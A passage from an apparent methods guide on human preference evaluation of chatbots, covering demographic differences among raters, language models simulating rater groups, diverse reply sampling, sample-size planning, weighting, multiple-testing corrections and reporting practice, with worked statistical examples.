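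The evidence for wide variation within countries is weaker than it looks, because each person's score is based on very few choices. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about seven concerned each dimension, and fewer counted if the participant sometimes chose the ordinary answer. If everyone in a country had identical tastes and picked each of the three scored replies a third of the time, the average of seven such choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. People's scores would still range from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and every combination of values would appear.

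Participants often chose different replies to the same prompt, but the spread of scores can't show how much those choices reflect lasting tastes. A better test would be to score each person on half of their prompts and check whether that score predicts their choices on the other half.

### When all the replies are alike

Participants could choose between different values only because the researchers had given them replies that expressed those values. To see which values chatbots express by default, the researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional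 and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies matched only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. But if the lowest model scores were 0.5 and everyone chose among the three replies at random, about 35% of people would still be counted. The 41% is therefore poor evidence that people differ from one another. The evidence that the models lean in one direction is stronger, because each model's score on a dimension averages its replies to every prompt for that dimension.

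This lean matters for preference studies because raters can choose only among the replies they see. Developers usually generate the candidates independently. When the researchers did this, only 15% of sets of four replies contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one survival reply. If every reply has the same chance q of being traditional, then 1 - (1 - q)⁴ = 15%, so q is about 4%.

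With replies this similar, even a perfectly representative panel can reveal very little about how groups differ. Suppose half of a population picks a religious reply over a secular one 80% of the time, and the other half does so 20% of the time. On such pairs, two people from different halves disagree 68% of the time, and two people from the same half disagree 32% of the time. But if only 4% of replies are religious, fewer than 8% of pairs offer that choice. If people choose at random on the other pairs, the disagreement rates over all pairs are about 51.4% and 48.6%, a difference of less than 3 points instead of 36.

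Making a model choose its words more randomly did not reliably produce replies with more varied values. A simple instruction to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values, worked much better. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

| Value | Sets of four with at least one such reply, independent | Sets of four with at least one such reply, deliberately varied | Independent replies needed to match |
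|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% | About 23 |
| Survival | 30% | 53% | About 9 |

The last column assumes that the chance of each kind of reply is the same for every prompt. Few raters would read 23 replies before choosing one.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn more from the varied replies. GPT-4o stood in for a rater with fixed values, picking from each set of replies to PRISM's prompts the one that best expressed a given value. Llama models fine-tuned on its choices from independently generated replies expressed the value barely better than before, even when the replies came from PRISM's original 21 models. Those fine-tuned on its choices from deliberately varied replies, all generated by a single model, expressed the value better than their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. No people took part in this test, so it shows only that the varied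 replies contained information that the others lacked.

Varied replies are useful for learning what people want, but an evaluator comparing two existing chatbots needs the replies those chatbots actually give. If both give secular advice, a religious and a non-religious rater may have no reason to disagree about which is better. A small difference between groups is then the correct result for that pair of chatbots, though it doesn't measure what the two raters would prefer if they had more choice.

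The researchers also used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset separate from the survey. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. With that many, analysts can check whether someone who picks a traditional reply to one prompt tends to do so again, which is hardly possible with the survey's seven choices per person.

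### Predicting one person's judgment from demographic traits

If people within a group often disagree, knowing a person's group should do little to help predict that person's judgments. Most direct tests of this use ratings of offensiveness, toxicity or politeness, and none of the tests described below measured which of two texts people prefer. Preferences may depend on demographic traits more or less than these ratings do.

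*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a collection of ratings by people who matched the US population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. In another, 506 people rated the politeness of workplace emails on a similar scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were from the first group in each comparison than from the second, after adjusting for the other traits and for differences between the texts.

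| Groups compared | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white raters | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Women and men | -0.02 (not significant) | -0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05 (not significant) | -0.14 |

Pei and Jurgens conclude that background plays a significant role, but their analysis did not allow for rater effects. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The 0.18 gap in offensiveness ratings between Black and Asian raters, published with a standard error of 0.045, would then no longer be significant.

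Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each rater. No demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, and they suggest that allowing for individual raters may explain the change. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so modest differences between groups may still exist. Some traits mattered only for certain texts. For example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

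In a second dataset, of hate speech ratings, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An average across all raters could hide both differences. But such patterns may not be stable. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both.

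In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a program to predict the toxicity labels of 5,002 individual raters from each rater's earlier labels. They then gave the program each rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and in a control version shuffled these traits among the raters.

For women, the program scored 62.23 without gender information, 62.25 with it and 62.41 with shuffled genders, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels. None of the four demographic traits significantly improved the program's scores when it already had a person's judgments of other comments.

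Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Demographics*) fine-tuned a language model on 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. When familiar raters judged new texts, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it an identifying number for each rater improved them much more. For raters whose earlier judgments the model had never seen, the four traits made a negligible improvement.

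The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. When only one rater is a non-binary white graduate aged 35 to 39, those traits identify that rater, so the model can learn one person's habits without learning anything about the group. The ten-person panel confounds person and group in the same way.

The result for new raters does not rule out group differences. The model trained on only 183 raters for offensiveness and 86 for safety, which is probably too few to learn modest differences between groups.

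Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much demographic groups differ in three collections of offensiveness and safety ratings. Among people rating the same text, no single trait explained more than 2.6% of the variation in POPQUORN, 1.7% in DICES or 6.2% in D3CODE, whose raters come from several countries. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

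### Why small effects on individuals can matter for a panel

Like the 1% figure from HUMAINE, these small percentages are compatible with group differences large enough to bias a panel. If one of two equally large groups prefers system B in 58% of comparisons and the other in 42%, group membership explains 2.6% of the variance in individual votes, which is the square of the gap between their preference shares (0.16²). Two people from the same group are then 2.6 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

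| Gap between the groups | Variance explained | Correct guesses about one person | Error if one group fills 80% of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25% | 52.5% | 1.5 points |
| 10 points | 1% | 55% | 3 points |
| 16 points | 2.6% | 58% | 4.8 points |
| 25 points | 6.2% | 62.5% | 7.5 points |

Averages reveal gaps that are hard to see in individual votes, because individual differences cancel out. Wang and colleagues express this as a formula for predicting the average judgment of n people:

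expected squared error = error in predicting their typical judgment + σ²/n.

Here σ² is the variation between individuals that their traits cannot explain. In the example, ignoring a person's group means predicting 50% instead of 58% or 42%, which adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the squared error. For one person, the unexplained variation is about 0.244, so ignoring the group accounts for less than 3% of the error. For the average of 100 people from one group, the unexplained variation falls to about 0.0024, so ignoring the group accounts for over 70% of the error.

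Inferring a person's preference from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. Even if young women on average prefer the shorter of two summaries, a particular young woman may well prefer the longer one.

The variance figures are also a limited guide to panel bias because they describe disagreement about single texts. One group may find some texts more offensive than another group does and other texts less offensive, and these differences can cancel out when an evaluator averages over many texts. A trait that explains 2.6% of the variation on each text could therefore produce a 16-point gap in the overall result, or no gap.

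### Trained writers and general readers

Some traits that recruitment forms rarely record may divide people more than age or gender does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. Both groups read pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long and in the style of a well-known author. A human writer wrote one excerpt in each pair and a language model wrote the other, and participants did not know which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another they chose the one closer to the author's style.

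In one condition, the researchers prompted the models with samples of the author's writing. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they are. For the quality of prompted text, the ratio among the trained writers is 0.13, which the paper describes as a preference for human writing of up to eight to one. This ratio divides the odds that the writers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. In a choice between two texts, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which means that the writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The same conversion reproduces the percentages the paper gives for the fine-tuned models.

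| Text and question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% | 80% |

The two groups favoured opposite texts only when they judged the quality of prompted AI. General readers had no clear preference on style, and both groups favoured the fine-tuned models, general readers more strongly. The 30-point gap on quality is larger than chance can explain. The 95% intervals, which account for repeated judgments by the same people, are about 20% to 35% for the trained writers and 55% to 60% for general readers.

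Expertise may not be the whole explanation. The 28 writers had also produced the human excerpts. None judged their own, but they judged work by people with the same training and may have recognised and favoured its conventions. They also disliked prompted excerpts more when an automatic detector scored them as more obviously artificial, a pattern that was much weaker among general readers. The writers may therefore have been reacting partly to signs of AI authorship, such as clichés.

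General readers also disagreed widely among themselves. Their kappa, an agreement measure similar to alpha, was only 0.08 for the quality of prompted text, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their 57% is a slight overall leaning and a poor guide to any one reader's preference.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used five datasets with 101 readers and 1,471 stories to estimate which features of a story each reader's scores depended on. They then grouped readers whose scores depended on similar features. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to features such as readability and varied vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes and the story's emotional course.

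Marco and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed over whether AI writes better fiction than people. But each dataset had only one type of reader, and the datasets used different stories and scoring methods, so some of the apparent effect of expertise could come from those differences. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide stronger evidence because both of their groups judged the same pairs.

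### Language models in place of missing raters

If a panel lacks raters from some group, an evaluator might ask a language model to answer as a member of that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models and ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy by people in the US. Each model rated texts on a five-point scale, first without a profile and then with one, such as "woman" or "Black woman". The study compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from people in that group.

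Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. It helped five of the 12 models with this training, which are more like the chatbots people use, and made five worse.

The average effect on these instruction-trained models was close to zero, but the models did worse for some groups. The largest declines were on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black rater made its answers less like those of real Black raters, by 0.074 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. That is the same as moving about 30% of the model's answers one step further away on the five-point scale.

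The models mostly exaggerated or invented group differences. The table compares how far real groups' offensiveness ratings were from the overall average with how far a profile shifted the instruction-trained models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters | -0.018 | -0.026 |
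| Asian raters | -0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models predicted that they would be noticeably higher. An evaluator who used simulated women to fill a gap in the panel would have found a gender difference that did not appear in the real ratings.

The real ratings are an uncertain standard because each comment had only about eight of them. A small group's view of a comment therefore often rested on one or two people. The researchers checked that differences in the number of raters did not explain their main pattern, but the sizes of the real differences in the table could still partly reflect which individuals happened to take part.

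Wang and colleagues report more encouraging results. Giving models profiles of people barely changed the accuracy of predictions about individuals, but it improved predictions of group and population averages. In some cases, the models were asked to reason about how a person's background might affect their reaction. For models that relied on prompts alone, the correlation between predicted and actual group judgments rose only from about 0.27 to 0.30.

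Some of the improvement may also have little to do with demographic knowledge. Without profiles, a model has no information that distinguishes one rater of a comment from another. If it answers "yes" for all of them, its estimate of the share who find the comment offensive is 100%. Profiles make the answers vary, which can make the estimate more realistic even if the model assigns the wrong views to each group. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would separate the two explanations.

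None of these studies tested simulated raters on preferences between texts. An evaluator needs judgments from the real group to check whether a simulated group matches it, and a narrow panel lacks those judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting should not replace recruiting people from the groups of interest.

### Demographic quotas or other traits?

The best argument for demographic quotas is that a panel only has to get the average right. A quota for age can correct a real difference between age groups, such as the one HUMAINE seems to have found, even if age barely helps predict any one person's vote. Quotas are also practical, because people can state their age in a few seconds and an evaluator can use census data to check the panel's balance and weight the results.

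Quotas also help with texts that concern a particular group. For comments with slurs aimed at women, Maurer and colleagues recommend ratings from many women of different backgrounds.

Other traits are worth measuring because a demographically balanced panel can still be narrow in the ways that matter most. The 28 trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were fairly diverse in gender and ethnicity, yet their verdict on prompted AI differed from general readers' by 30 points. A panel of only such writers would therefore be off by about 30 points for a product aimed at general readers. By comparison, if men and women differed by 10 points, a panel of only men would be off by 5.

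Raters' attitudes may be informative too, but some are too close to the judgment itself. Maurer and colleagues analysed three samples from a large collection of toxicity ratings. The only two rater characteristics that mattered in all three were whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. People who want a comment removed will tend to call it toxic. Evaluators can't use such questions to recruit a panel, because people can answer them only after reading the text.

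More general traits, such as reading habits, experience with chatbots or a liking for detailed answers, avoid this problem because recruiters can ask about them in advance. Their main disadvantage is that no census records how common they are. An evaluator who finds that experienced and inexperienced users prefer different chatbots needs to know how many of each are in the target population. A company can survey its own users to find out, but an evaluator studying the general public would need a separate representative survey, and demographic quotas are a common way to build one.

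## How to plan, analyse and report a demographic breakdown

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots, A or B, adults in one country prefer, and whether the answer depends on age. It recruits 600 people through an online platform and asks each for one judgment. The company randomly assigns each person a different prompt, so a gap between age groups can't come from what people chose to ask, as it could in PRISM and HUMAINE.

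### How many people a group comparison needs

For two equal groups with N judgments in total and preference shares near one half, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 1/√N. That is twice the standard error of the overall share from the same judgments, so detecting a gap between groups takes four times as many judgments as detecting an overall margin of the same size. With 90% power, detecting an overall margin of 0.10 takes 263 judgments, and detecting a gap of 0.10 between two groups takes about 1,050, or 525 in each.

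If one group is smaller, its share is less certain and the total rises further.

| Gap between the groups | Total judgments, equal groups | Total if one group is 20% of the panel | Total if one group is 10% of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 260 | 410 | 730 |
| 10 points | 1,050 | 1,640 | 2,920 |
| 5 points | 4,200 | 6,570 | 11,700 |

These figures are for 90% power and independent judgments. With 600 raters, the company can expect to detect an overall share of about 57%, but not a 10-point gap between age groups.

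Suppose the company sets no quotas and the platform's younger members take half the places, giving a panel of 300 people under 35, 200 aged 35 to 54 and 100 aged 55 and over. The company can then reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more between the youngest and oldest groups. Quotas of 200 per group would have lowered that to about 16 points with the same number of judgments, though older people may take longer to recruit.

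### Choosing the groups in advance

A company that also records gender, education and region could run a dozen tests. If no groups differed, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance (1 - 0.95¹²) of producing at least one false positive. Tests on the same people overlap, which usually lowers that figure somewhat. But if the company reports only the significant result, readers can't take the other eleven tests into account.

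Preregistration, publishing a dated plan before collecting data, lets readers see which tests the evaluator intended. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a detailed form for describing human evaluations, and recommends completing it before the experiment starts. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions from an earlier version of the form for use in preregistration. The questions cover statistical power, the raters' background and how responses are processed, but not which groups the researchers will compare, so an evaluator has to add that.

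The company's plan can be short. The main result will be B's preference share, weighted to match the ages of the country's adults. The company will run one test of whether preferences differ among the three age groups and label every other comparison exploratory. The plan also has to set the group boundaries in advance, because an evaluator who can move a boundary from 55 to 50 or 60 after seeing the data has three chances to find a difference.

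### Asking people who they are

Ethnicity and nationality are harder to ask about than age. As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce Haber and colleagues' description of 14 annotators who labelled online attacks for a 2023 study. The annotators gave their ethnicity in their own words, and their answers included ethnic groups, islands and a continent. Two answered Chinese, two Malay, two Gorontalo and two Asian. One each answered Minang, Javanese, Flores, Sumatra and mixed, and one declined to answer.

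Free-text answers let people describe themselves accurately, which OpenAI's contractors could not do when their survey had no South Asian option. But an evaluator can't weight these answers to a census that uses different categories. A reasonable compromise is to use the census categories, add a box for self-description and a "prefer not to say" option, and decide how to group the written answers before seeing any preferences. People who decline to answer should have their own row in the table, because otherwise readers can't tell how many there were or whether they preferred different outputs.

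A single question about country can also mislead. Of the 60 PRISM participants born in Asia, at most 18 still lived there. Country of birth, nationality, country of residence and first language are separate traits, and an evaluator should ask about whichever could plausibly affect the judgments. Asking about language is better than inferring it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded birth and residence separately in their audit of annotation papers, but counted annotators as native speakers if their reported ethnicity matched the language of the task. That rule would count a Korean American who grew up speaking only English as a native speaker of Korean.

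Every extra question also adds a privacy risk. European data protection law places stricter limits on information about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, and Belz and Thomson's form includes a question on whether the study contains such data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers should not respond to calls for more demographic reporting by collecting sensitive information they don't need. A company has no good reason to ask about religion if it doesn't plan to analyse it.

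Publishing results for small groups can reveal one person's answers. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI-written emotional support, the five psychology experts who rated replies were four women and one man, all Korean and in their twenties or early thirties. If the researchers had also published an average rating of 4.0 for the whole panel and 4.1 for the women, anyone could have calculated the man's average as 5 × 4.0 - 4 × 4.1 = 3.6. A colleague who knew him would then have learned how he rated the replies.

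To prevent this, an evaluator can set a minimum group size, such as ten people, and publish no results for smaller groups. They also have to check that readers can't recover a hidden result by subtraction, as in this example. Publishing counts for one trait at a time is safer than publishing every combination of age, gender and ethnicity. Results for a group of fewer than ten people are usually too uncertain to be useful, so withholding them loses little information.

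### Paying raters and reporting the rate

The *MindTailor* panel received about $3.50 per item. The researchers expected an item to take 20 minutes, which makes $10.50 an hour, and they note that this exceeds the South Korean minimum wage. Readers can check this calculation. Its weakest part is the expected time, because the rate falls to $7 an hour if an item took 30 minutes. Reporting the median time raters took would show the typical hourly rate.

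*InsightRAG* (2026), a study of machine-written research surveys, reports paying doctoral students $8 for about an hour but does not report where they lived. That may be good pay in one country and below the legal minimum in another. Pay may also affect who joins a panel, since a low rate is more likely to put off people who have better-paid work. Evaluators who recruit in several countries should therefore report the rate in each.

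### Weighting the result

Here are the company's results. The last column is each rater's weight, which is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel.

| Age | Raters | Prefer B | Preference share for B (95% interval) | Share of panel | Share of population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 300 | 180 | 60% (54.5% to 65.5%) | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 35 to 54 | 200 | 108 | 54% (47.1% to 60.9%) | 33.3% | 35% | 1.05 |
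| 55 and over | 100 | 46 | 46% (36.2% to 55.8%) | 16.7% | 35% | 2.10 |

Without weights, 334 of the 600 raters prefer B, or 55.7%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 59.6%. The company would report a clear win. With weights, B's share is

0.30 × 60% + 0.35 × 54% + 0.35 × 46% = 53.0%.

The variance of the population-weighted result is the sum of each group's squared population share multiplied by the variance of that group's result. The standard error is 2.3 points, so the interval runs from 48.5% to 57.5%. Because the interval includes 50%, the result is no longer a clear win.

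The estimate fell because the panel had too many young people, who like B most. The interval also widened, because more than a third of the result now depends on 100 older raters. The effective sample size shows how much precision the weighting cost:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 600²/769.5 ≈ 468.

The 600 raters therefore give about as much precision as 468 raters from a panel that already matched the population. With 200 people in each age group, the weights would have been close to 1 and the effective sample size about 597.

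A worse imbalance would have reduced the effective sample size much further. If only 10 of the 600 raters had been 55 or over and 390 had been under 35, each older rater would have counted 21 times, leaving an effective sample size of about 76. In that case, it is better to recruit more older people or to limit the claim to adults under 55.

The weighted result is compatible with a slight preference for A and with a moderate one for B. It also depends on the assumption that the older people on the platform resemble other older people in the country. The company should publish both figures but lead with the weighted one, because it is the main result specified in the plan. Choosing the main result in advance prevents an evaluator from picking the more flattering figure afterwards.

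### Testing the difference between groups

The company has no good evidence that people under 35 and people aged 35 to 54 differ in their preference for B. B's lead is highly significant among people under 35 (p = 0.0005) and not significant among those aged 35 to 54 (p = 0.26), but the gap between the two groups is only 6 points, with an interval from -3 to 15 points (p = 0.18). Only the first lead is significant partly because the under-35 group is bigger and so has a narrower interval.

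Comparing the intervals by eye can cause the opposite mistake, which is to miss a significant difference. The youngest and oldest groups differ by 14 points, with an interval of 3 to 25 points (p = 0.015), even though their own intervals overlap between 54.5% and 55.8%. To test whether two groups differ, the evaluator has to calculate the gap between them and the gap's standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors.

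With three groups, it is best to begin with one joint test of whether they all share the same preference. If they did, each group's share should be close to the panel's 55.7%. The test adds up the squared distances from that figure, multiplying each by the size of the group, and divides the total by 0.557 × 0.443:

(300 × 0.043² + 200 × 0.017² + 100 × 0.097²)/0.247 ≈ 6.3.

If preferences did not vary with age, three groups would produce a total this large or larger about 4% of the time (p = 0.043). That is modest evidence that preferences do vary with age. The size of the variation is very uncertain. If a panel can reliably detect only gaps of 19 points or more, its statistically significant estimates of smaller gaps will tend to be too large.

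Age groups have a natural order, so the company could instead have planned a test for a steady change with age. That test gives p = 0.012 because the preference for B falls at each step. Planning it would have been a good choice, but switching to it after seeing the results would be another way of picking the more impressive number.

### Correcting for several tests

The company planned one test, so it can compare 0.043 with the usual threshold of 0.05. If it had planned to test age and three other traits with equal priority, the simplest correction, Bonferroni, would have divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the age result would not have been significant.

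Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and finds at least as many real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/3 (about 0.017), the next below 0.05/2 (0.025) and the last below 0.05, and the evaluator stops at the first failure. For the company's three pairs of age groups, the p-values are 0.015, 0.18 and 0.19. The first is below 0.017, so the gap between the youngest and oldest groups remains significant. The second is above 0.025, so the evaluator stops there and does not count the other two gaps as findings.

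The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are strict, which suits claims that the evaluator wants others to rely on. For an exploratory search, the Benjamini-Hochberg method may be more useful because it allows some false positives but limits their expected proportion among the significant results. Suppose the four smallest p-values from twelve tests are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1. At the 0.05 level, only the first is significant under Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg uses thresholds of 0.05/12 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/12 for the second and 3 × 0.05/12 for the third, continuing in the same way, so the first three are significant. The evaluator could then test those three differences on new raters.

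No method can correct for tests that the evaluator has forgotten or left out. The report should therefore give the number of comparisons and the result of each, including the unremarkable ones.

### When to use partial pooling or a mixed model

Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on the group's size and on how much the groups' true preferences vary. If those preferences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the oldest group's own 46% gets about half the weight and the average of about 54% gets the rest, so the pooled estimate is about 50%. The youngest group's own 60% gets three quarters of the weight, so its estimate falls only to about 59%. Weighting the pooled estimates to the population gives B 54% instead of 53%.

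If the standard deviation is 10 points, however, the estimate for the oldest group is about 48%. Three groups are too few to show which standard deviation is closer to the truth, so the company's answer would depend heavily on which one it assumed. Partial pooling is more useful for a panel from 30 countries, where there are enough groups to estimate how much countries vary and some countries have only a dozen raters.

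A mixed model solves a different problem, which arises when each person judges several items or several people judge the same item. Its basic form is

log-odds that a rater prefers B on an item = baseline + age effect + rater effect + item effect.

The model assumes that rater effects and item effects each vary around zero, and it estimates how widely each varies. It then compares the gap between age groups with the differences among people of the same age.

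The company doesn't need this model, because each person gave only one judgment and no two people judged the same prompt. It would need the model if 60 people had given ten judgments each. In that case, with rater effects as large as those in the earlier invented panel, the design effect would be about 1.36 and the p-value for age would rise from 0.04 to about 0.10.

The basic model also assumes that age has the same effect on every item, but older people might dislike B only when it answers questions about technology. The evaluator can allow for this by letting the age effect vary by item, which usually widens the interval. The results are in log-odds, and the evaluator should convert them to percentage points because readers easily misread odds ratios.

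| Situation | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Panel and target population differ in age or another known trait | Weight the group results to the population |
| A few large groups, named in the plan | One joint test, then pairs of groups with Holm's method |
| A search through many traits | Benjamini-Hochberg, then a new sample to confirm |
| Many groups, some of them small | Partial pooling |
| Several judgments per person, or several people per item | Mixed model with rater and item terms |
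| Several judgments per person, but only a handful of people | One average per person, with no claims about groups |

Evaluators can combine these methods. A study of 30 countries in which everyone judges 20 items may need a mixed model with partial pooling across countries, followed by weighting.

### What to report

The table sets out the details that readers need, with entries for the invented study.

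| Detail | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adults in one country who ask a chatbot everyday questions |
| Recruitment | Online platform, no age quotas |
| People and judgments | 600 people, one judgment each, on 600 prompts |
| Group counts | 300 under 35, 200 aged 35 to 54, 100 aged 55 and over |
| Pay | $0.40 for about two minutes, or $12 an hour |
| Overall result | B preferred by 53.0% weighted (48.5% to 57.5%), 55.7% unweighted (51.7% to 59.6%) |
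| Group results | Shares and intervals for all three groups, with one planned joint test (p = 0.04) |
| Ties | Raters could not declare a tie |
| Missing data | 40 more people left before judging: 10 under 35, 10 aged 35 to 54, 20 aged 55 and over |
| Weights | 0.60, 1.05 and 2.10, from census figures for age; effective sample size 468 |
| Not asked | Gender, education, experience with chatbots |

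Even a small amount of missing data can change a group's result. If all 20 of the older people who left had stayed and chosen B, B's share in the oldest group would have been 66 of 120, or 55%. If none of them had chosen B, it would have been 38%. These cases are extreme, but they show that the people who left could have changed which chatbot the group preferred.

If the company had allowed ties, it should have reported them for each group. Older participants in HUMAINE declared more ties than younger ones, so leaving ties out of the preference share would shrink an older group that is already small. Without the last row of the table, readers may assume that the company looked for differences by gender or education and found none.

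Counts are more informative than a general description. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its 115 participants, who made 441 evaluations, as a "highly balanced mix of expert and general-user perspectives". Its table of ages shows that 53 participants were 45 or older and only seven were 35 to 44. At the average of just under four evaluations each, those seven would have supplied about 27, far too few for a separate result. The description refers to expertise rather than age, but a reader without the table could easily assume that the panel was balanced in other ways too.

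Existing forms cover much of this list. Belz and Thomson's form covers the number of evaluators, recruitment, training, preregistration, exclusions and ethics approval. Where evaluators differ in traits such as gender, age or location, Belz and Thomson ask for the number in each subgroup. They also state that every evaluation should include a power analysis. However, they do not ask about the target population or the number of judgments per person, and they ask whether evaluators were paid, but not how much.

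The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organises major conferences on language technology, has a checklist with questions about raters' recruitment, pay and demographic traits. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared this checklist and that of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with 22 concerns about evaluation they collected from 257 papers. Both checklists cover pay and the reporting of statistical uncertainty, but neither covers statistical power or the choice of significance threshold. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 in their collection, which was not exhaustive, discussed power, significance thresholds or the reliability of statistical tests.

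### How often researchers report these details

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. They checked each paper for 20 details and counted any mention, however vague. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but half the papers reported seven or fewer. While 77% gave the number of annotators (most often three), only 29% mentioned payment and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

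Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit goes back to 2018, so it can show change over time. The table gives the percentage of annotation tasks for which papers reported each detail.

| Detail | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of birth | 0.5% | 2.9% |
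| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |

Reporting has clearly improved, but papers still rarely give annotators' age and gender. The rise in reporting of education may be partly an artefact, because the researchers' extraction rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, and the use of experts nearly doubled over the same period. Age and gender are less relevant to some of these tasks, such as marking grammatical structure, than to preference judgments.

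Overall reporting scores were rising quickly before the ACL introduced its checklist in 2022 and rose more slowly afterwards, so the checklist does not seem to have caused the improvement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that it may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

Completing a checklist does not guarantee careful work. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. Researchers who answered "no" to a question were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were very brief, empty or otherwise poor. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

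Two completed datasheets show how differently researchers can handle the question about statistical power. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of Quebec French, leaves the placeholder "X" as its answer. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, reports a power of 0.33 for comparing two automatic measures. That is low, but reporting it lets readers see that the comparison would miss a difference of the assumed size about two times in three.

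Mei and colleagues argue that a good account can be short, and offer as a model a paragraph about their own study that covers who the annotators were, how they trained and how well they agreed. But its agreement figures don't match those in the paper's methods section. Agreement on yes-or-no questions is 73% in one place and 81% in the other. Producing the text and the tables from the same data file would prevent such mismatches.

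### What a team with ten raters may claim

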